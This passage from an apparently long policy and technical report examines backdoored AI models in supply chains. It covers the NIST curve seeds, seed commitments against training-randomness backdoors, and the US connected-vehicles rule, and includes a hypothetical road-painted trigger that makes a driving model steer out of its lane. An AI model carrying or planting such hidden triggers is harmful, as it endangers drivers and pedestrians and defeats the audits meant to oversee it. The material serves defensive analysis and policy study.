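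Microsoft researchers Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson pointed out this possibility in 2007, but they could not establish whether anyone knew *d*, because the constants would look the same either way. The strongest evidence came from leaked documents that news organizations reported on in 2013, and NIST dropped the generator the following year. Cook's *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves* (2026) states that the NSA put a backdoor in the generator.

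### The seeds of the elliptic curves

Suspicion then spread to other numbers from the NSA. *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) attributes almost every choice in NIST's elliptic-curve standards to the NSA, including the curves themselves, which protect many secure websites.

In 2000, NIST published a 20-byte seed for each of its main elliptic curves. Anyone could hash the seed and confirm that the result produced the curve. The hash kept the NSA from choosing a curve directly, but the agency could have tried seed after seed until one produced a curve with a weakness that only it knew about. When a researcher asked NIST how it had chosen the curves, it replied in 2019 that it had no relevant documents, according to MuckRock's *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*.

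Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) announced in October that the seeds for the NIST elliptic curves came from an ordinary random number generator started from the computer's clock. This disproved the best earlier explanation, that an NSA employee, Jerry Solinas, had hashed a joke along the lines of "Give Bob and Jerry a raise". Valsorda (2026), in *The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, wrote a separate program that reproduced the result. For P-256, the most widely used curve, the clock read 01:52:34 UTC on August 16, 1997, and the generator's 1,842nd candidate became the seed.

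A coincidental match is practically impossible. Trying 10,000 candidates for every second of 1997 and 1998 gives about 630 billion seeds, and the chance that any of them would match a given 20-byte seed by accident is less than 1 in 10³⁶.

The explanation also limits what the NSA could have done. Valsorda estimates that the agency would have had about 2³⁰ (one billion) choices, even if it could have picked any second in those two years and any of the first 16 suitable candidates. Under the most serious theory of how it might have rigged a curve, it would have needed about 2⁷⁰, roughly a trillion times as many.

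Nobody knows why about half of the suitable candidates never appeared in the standards, but Valsorda's estimate allows for this. According to *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026), Anthropic also left one seed for a less common type of curve unexplained.

Researchers had studied the curves for more than 25 years without finding a weakness, but the NSA could still have known of one that they didn't. A reproducible account of how the agency chose the seeds came much closer to settling whether such a weakness existed.

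### Recording a model's random numbers

The same approach would help against the backdoor in the second theorem, which depends only on tampering with random numbers. The auditor needs evidence of where those numbers came from, because the planted pattern looks random and examining the numbers alone is not enough.

The simplest solution is for the buyer to choose a short seed and require the supplier to generate every random number from it with a published program. The auditor can then regenerate the numbers and check a repeatable training run against them. If neither side trusts the other to choose the seed, the supplier can first send a hash of a secret number. The buyer replies with its own number, the supplier reveals the secret, and they combine the two numbers into the seed. Neither side can steer the result, although the supplier could still quit if it disliked the outcome.

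Goldwasser and colleagues suggest similar measures in their 2022 paper, along with mathematical proofs that the supplier ran the training correctly. Producing such a proof takes far more work than the training. They also warn that this approach suits a supplier that only provides computing power, because one that also designs the model can put a backdoor in the design and then follow that design faithfully.

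A hospital or carmaker needs to put these terms in the contract before training starts. Researchers could trace the NSA's seeds 29 years later because someone had used a clock and a standard generator, which left few enough possibilities to search. If a supplier draws its random numbers from a physical noise source and keeps no record, there may be nothing to trace.

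## The US connected vehicles rule: judging software by its origin

A carmaker that can't inspect a model well enough to trust it can refuse to buy from suppliers it distrusts. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, made that choice for the whole US passenger car market. It barred Chinese and Russian suppliers from providing software that connects cars to outside networks or drives them without a human, whether or not anyone has checked the software for hidden behaviors.

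### What the rule bars

The text of the rule, in eCFR's *ICTS Supply Chain* (2025), contains three main prohibitions.

| What the rule bars | Starting date |
|---|---|
| Connected cars from makers under Chinese or Russian control, whoever wrote the software | Model year 2027 |
| Cars with Chinese or Russian connectivity or automated-driving software | Model year 2027 |
| Imports of Chinese or Russian connectivity hardware | Model year 2030, or January 1, 2029 for parts without a model year |

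Connectivity means radio communication above 450 megahertz, such as cellular, Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. Cameras, radar and satellite navigation receivers don't count. The rule does not cover medical devices, or vehicles rated above 10,000 pounds (4,536 kilograms), such as a Yutong bus like the one in Oslo. The Bureau of Industry and Security announced plans for a separate rule on commercial vehicles in *Securing the Information and Communications Technology and Services Supply Chain* (2025).

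A supplier can count as Chinese because of where it is, who owns it or who controls it. An American company's subsidiary in China counts, because Chinese law applies to it. So does a company elsewhere if Chinese shareholders or directors can block its important decisions. In one of the bureau's examples, three of a company's eight directors are Chinese citizens, and major decisions need 75% of the votes. The other five directors have only 62.5%, so the three can block any major decision. But software doesn't count as Chinese merely because a foreign company's Chinese employees wrote it.

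### What the definitions leave out

The rule covers a driving system only if it can perform "the entire dynamic driving task" on a sustained basis. On the industry's automation scale of Level 0 to Level 5, the bureau takes this to mean Level 3 and above, where the system takes over from the driver under at least some conditions. Driver assistance at Levels 1 and 2, such as lane keeping, is therefore exempt. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, a carmakers' group, asked the bureau to state that exemption in the rule, but the bureau considered this unnecessary.

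For an auditor of AI models, the rule's largest gap is that it leaves out Level 2 driving software. A pedestrian detector in a Level 2 car can contain the same backdoor as one in a Level 3 car, and a carmaker might use the same weights in both. If Stellantis sold cars with Momenta's driver assistance in the US, the rule would apparently not cover the driving software.

Firmware is exempt from the software ban too. The bureau reasoned that firmware usually ships with its chip, so banning the firmware would amount to banning the chip. According to ArentFox Schiff's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*, the bureau later confirmed that it treats firmware as connectivity hardware. That firmware therefore falls under the 2030 ban. The rule does not ban driving-system hardware, so a carmaker can keep running an American pedestrian detector on a Chinese accelerator that has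 no part in the car's communications, even though a malicious accelerator can alter a model as it runs.

The rule is less clear about models that run on an accelerator. It covers only software that runs on a system's "primary processing unit", which the bureau describes as the central or graphics processor that runs the applications and operating system. Software on a secondary processor may be exempt. When Shin compiled an object detector for the DEEPX accelerator, the compiler left part of it to run on the ordinary processor. On a strict reading, how much of a model the rule covers could therefore depend on how the compiler divides it.

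The rule also exempts software components made before March 17, 2026, as long as no company under Chinese or Russian control maintains or alters them afterward. The bureau wanted to spare carmakers from tracing who wrote old code and to give them a year to take over its maintenance. The date is a poor guide to hidden behavior, because a backdoor planted in 2025 can legally stay in the car, while a security fix from the same supplier in April 2026 ends the exemption. The exemption does at least stop that supplier from adding anything new. According to ArentFox Schiff, even old software counts as covered if a foreign person supplies it after the cutoff.

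Under the rule, a single Chinese component makes the whole driving suite count as Chinese. Commenters asked for the ban to apply only above a minimum share of Chinese code, but the bureau refused because a supplier could dilute its share by adding harmless code. That reasoning fits AI models well, since a small component can contain a backdoor.

Open-source software is exempt only if its human-readable source code is available in full. The bureau added the words "in its entirety" with AI in mind, and explained that neural networks don't qualify if their developers withhold the source code or training data. Developers of open-weight models seldom publish all their training data, so the exemption would rarely apply to them. If a US company downloaded an open-weight Chinese vision model released after March 17, 2026, and adapted it for a Level 4 car, the adapted model would probably need an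 authorization. An older model might be exempt, because only the US company would have altered it after that date, but downloading it now might count as a new supply from abroad. The company could ask the bureau for an advisory opinion.

The rule's text does not address US companies that train their own models on a Chinese model's responses, although this training may pass on hidden behaviors.

### A lane-keeping model trained in China

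Suppose a European carmaker exports a 2027 car to the US with a lane-keeping model trained by a Chinese supplier. The car is connected and light enough for the rule to apply, but lane keeping is driver assistance, which the rule doesn't restrict, so the US importer can bring in the car with that model. The importer must file a declaration about the car's European connectivity software, because a foreign company has an interest in that software, but the declaration doesn't have to mention the lane-keeping model.

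Suppose the carmaker also uses the model in a Level 3 system that drives the car in highway traffic jams. The model becomes covered software, and the whole driving suite counts as Chinese under the rule. If the supplier delivered the model in 2025 and only the carmaker has retrained it since, the age exemption may apply. If the supplier retrained it in May 2026 to handle worn lane markings, the carmaker needs an authorization or a different model.

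A trigger painted on the road could make either car steer out of its lane. The driver of the Level 2 car is supposed to be watching and might correct the steering. That is a reason to treat the two cars differently, but the driver may have only a second or two to react. The bureau's original list of six systems to regulate included driver assistance, but the bureau cut the list to two after commenters urged it to narrow the rule.

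If a Chinese company controlled the European carmaker, the car would need an authorization even if a team in Europe had trained every model in it.

### Declarations and authorizations

Importers and manufacturers must file a declaration of conformity at least 60 days before the first import or sale of each model year. In it, they certify that no barred supplier designed, developed, manufactured or supplied the covered software, and that they checked their supply chain. They must keep records of the author, date, component name and supplier of every proprietary addition. They can rely on their suppliers' statements and don't have to submit a software bill of materials, though the Bureau of Industry and Security originally proposed requiring one. According to the bureau's slides, they don't need a response before going ahead.

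A declaration therefore documents a model's origin but not its behavior. An independent assessor can help prepare one by identifying suppliers and reviewing records and policies, but searching the model for triggers is not part of the assessor's task. A software update by itself does not require a new declaration, so a carmaker could replace its driving model every month without telling the bureau, as long as no barred supplier was involved.

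Companies have reason to complete the paperwork carefully, because a willful violation can lead to a fine of $1 million and, for a person, 20 years in prison. The rule's definition of "knowingly" includes deliberately avoiding the facts, so a carmaker can't protect itself by not asking where a model came from.

Two general authorizations cover uses such as cars that spend fewer than 30 days a year on public roads and cars imported only for re-export, according to DLA Piper's *Connected vehicles rule takes effect* (2026). A third, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *General Authorization No. 3* (2026), lets suppliers apply to join an Approved Supplier Registry. Carmakers could then use the listed product without submitting their own applications, unless they are under Chinese or Russian control. The bureau reviews each product's risks, can require safeguards before listing it, and can remove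 a supplier at any time. The bureau has apparently not yet published the registry, which its *General Authorizations* page describes as still to come.

A carmaker can also apply for a specific authorization for an import or sale that the rule would otherwise prohibit. It must explain how well it can limit Chinese or Russian government influence over the product, and it can offer controls such as software validation. The bureau can require an independent audit as a condition of authorization, which could bring inspection into a system based on origin. But the bureau keeps its decisions secret, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever required anyone to test a model for backdoors.

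### Enforcement so far

There appears to be no public record of a penalty under the rule. So far, companies have responded to it by rearranging their business or asking for permission, as AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) describes.

Ford asked for authorization to keep importing the Lincoln Nautilus, which it builds in China. It develops the car's software in the US, but workers install it in China. The bureau has warned that even assembly, packing and testing may count as making or supplying a product (ArentFox Schiff, *BIS Releases More FAQs on the Connected Vehicles Rule*). On December 1, *This government rule is the reason several foreign-made EVs are banned* (Bea, 2026) still listed Ford among the companies that had requested authorization. Ford expected to start importing 2027 models in January.

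Inspection could settle much of the Nautilus case. Ford has the original software, so it could check whether the copy installed in each arriving car has the same hash, though a match would not rule out changes to the chips or their firmware.

Volvo Cars, whose majority owner is the Chinese company Geely, said in May that it had received an authorization. The Italian tire maker Pirelli warned that one of its products risked a ban because of a large Chinese shareholder. Italy's government responded by limiting how many directors that shareholder could appoint, which reduced the risk without changing the product's software. Pirelli also said it would make the product in the US.

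A pending bill in Congress would tighten the rule by adding ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China, according to *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026). The bill would also cover more hardware and software, reduce the exemptions and end existing general authorizations by 2032, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues New General Authorization 3 Creating a Trusted Supplier Program*.

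### The case for judging by origin

The Bureau of Industry and Security argues that buyers can't see how a driving system reaches its decisions, which leaves the system open to poisoned data. This technical argument is close to what research on backdoors has found, and the cryptographic results support a stronger version of it.

The legal argument is that a supplier's current honesty offers little protection if its government can later give it orders. The bureau cites Chinese laws on intelligence, national security and counter-espionage that can compel companies to help the state, often without disclosing the request. Companies must also report newly discovered vulnerabilities to the Chinese authorities before patching them. An audit covers only one version of the software and can't assess orders the government hasn't given yet. A ban on the supplier also covers its future updates.

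China's rules make remote access more of a concern. Kong (2026), in *China to make car connectivity mandatory as US moves to tighten ban*, reported that new cars in China with smart driver assistance will have to support continuous safety monitoring and remote management. A government can have good safety reasons for requiring this. Carmakers could leave the function out of exported cars, but their engineers will already have built it.

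Origin can also be useful statistical evidence. Suppose 1 in 1,000 models from the barred suppliers has a backdoor, compared with 1 in 10,000 from everyone else. Changing suppliers then cuts the risk to a tenth. A clean result from a detector with 5% error rates, like the one in the TrojAI example, cuts the original risk to about a nineteenth. Together, the two would reduce it to about 1 in 190,000. Nobody knows the real rates, but changing suppliers would help more against a backdoor designed to evade the detector.

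### The case against

The rule provides no way to find a backdoor. A carmaker can comply fully and still sell a car with one if an approved supplier's engineer planted it or a contractor mislabeled the training images. Volkswagen's emissions software came from two German companies with no foreign adversary involved, and both could have signed truthful statements about its origin.

One of the bureau's own examples illustrates this weakness. To show what Russia can do with software, the bureau describes how Russian intelligence hacked SolarWinds, an American company, and used one of its updates to deliver malware to more than 18,000 users, including nine US government agencies. A rule based on the supplier's nationality would have allowed SolarWinds' software, but comparing the shipped update with a clean rebuild might have exposed the change.

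The evidence that Chinese suppliers would sabotage cars is also mostly indirect. One commenter called the threat hypothetical and argued that Chinese companies have good reason to avoid causing a conflict. The bureau accepted that many of the risks lie in the future, but replied that the strategic benefit of an attack could outweigh the consequences. That is plausible in a war but less convincing in peacetime, when a supplier could lose its foreign customers if a backdoor were discovered.

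Compliance is expensive, partly because global teams write much automotive software together. A suppliers' association asked whether the restrictions would apply to "a single line of code", and for a driving suite they more or less do. General Motors has told some suppliers to remove Chinese parts from their supply chains by 2027. Researchers at the Rhodium Group expect the hardware ban to be harder to meet than the software ban. Ma (2026) reported in *Ford, other automakers seek licenses for China-built models*, an article in China's state-run Global Times, that analysts argue the rule disrupts American carmakers' own plans. The newspaper has an interest in that conclusion, but Ford's application supports it.

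The rule can also protect American carmakers from competition, since it keeps Chinese carmakers out even if their cars contain no Chinese software. The bureau's justification is that a carmaker has privileged access to every system in its vehicles, much as Yutong had to its bus. But the bureau also presents Chinese subsidies and growing car exports as part of the threat, which are familiar arguments for trade protection. The exemptions for driver assistance and sensors also spared carmakers disruption, which suggests that economic costs influenced the rule's scope. Because authorizations are secret, it is hard to check whether the bureau treats American and foreign applicants alike.

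### Drones, medical devices and government AI

Congress did ask for an assessment of the Chinese drone maker DJI. A defense law signed in December 2024 gave a US national security agency one year to determine whether DJI's equipment posed an unacceptable risk. If no agency reached a conclusion, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) would have to add DJI to its list of barred equipment. DJI repeatedly asked for the review to begin, but no agency published one.

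On December 22, 2025, a day before the deadline, the FCC went further and added all new foreign-made drone models and critical components to the list, citing a security determination by the executive branch. Americans could keep flying the drones they owned, and shops could keep selling models the FCC had already approved. The law's default had left DJI in a weak position, because a clean product could not help it if nobody examined the product. The final measure also covered drones from allied countries, so it was no longer based on what Chinese law could compel DJI to do.

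No comparable US ban appears to cover Chinese medical devices, despite pressure from Florida's attorney general and Senator Cotton after the Contec case. Since June 2025, the EU has excluded Chinese companies from government medical device contracts worth more than €5 million and limited Chinese content in winning bids to half. It did this in response to Chinese barriers against European devices, not because of security, and China soon responded with its own restrictions. A hospital learns nothing about a device's hidden behavior by following the EU measure.

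The No Adversarial AI Act, a bill introduced in Congress in June 2025, would generally bar US agencies from using AI models from China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, with exceptions for purposes such as research and testing. The defense authorization act for 2026 directed the Defense Department to exclude DeepSeek's models from its systems. Neither measure would stop a private hospital from buying a triage assistant built on DeepSeek-R1.

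### Europe's plans and China's own restrictions

In January 2026 the European Commission proposed a revised Cybersecurity Act that would let the EU restrict high-risk suppliers across 18 critical sectors. Once the EU named such suppliers, mobile network operators would have 36 months to remove the suppliers' key components. In other sectors, the EU would assess the risks before choosing measures. The Commission counts connected vehicles and medical devices among the sensitive areas. The proposal needed the approval of the European Parliament and the member states to become law. It would extend the kind of decision Britain made about Huawei to other industries, but European carmakers already working with Chinese software suppliers would have more to lose than American carmakers.

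China has treated American cars with similar suspicion. In 2021 its military barred Teslas from its sites over concerns about what their cameras might record, and some government offices also restricted them. In April 2024 a Chinese carmakers' association and a national cybersecurity center announced that Tesla's Shanghai-built cars had met four data requirements, including hiding the faces of people outside the car and processing cabin data in the car. Some local authorities then lifted their restrictions. A foreign supplier could thus regain access by passing an inspection, but the inspection covered data handling and provided little evidence about hidden behavior in the driving software.

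China's questions to the American chipmaker Nvidia were harder to answer. In July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned the company to explain alleged backdoor risks in the H20, an AI chip made for the Chinese market, and to provide supporting documents. The concern had some basis, since US lawmakers had recently proposed requiring location tracking in exported AI chips, but the regulator published no technical evidence of a backdoor. Nvidia replied that its chips contain no backdoors or remote off switches. It could supply design documents and sample chips, but no document could rule out a future order from the US government.
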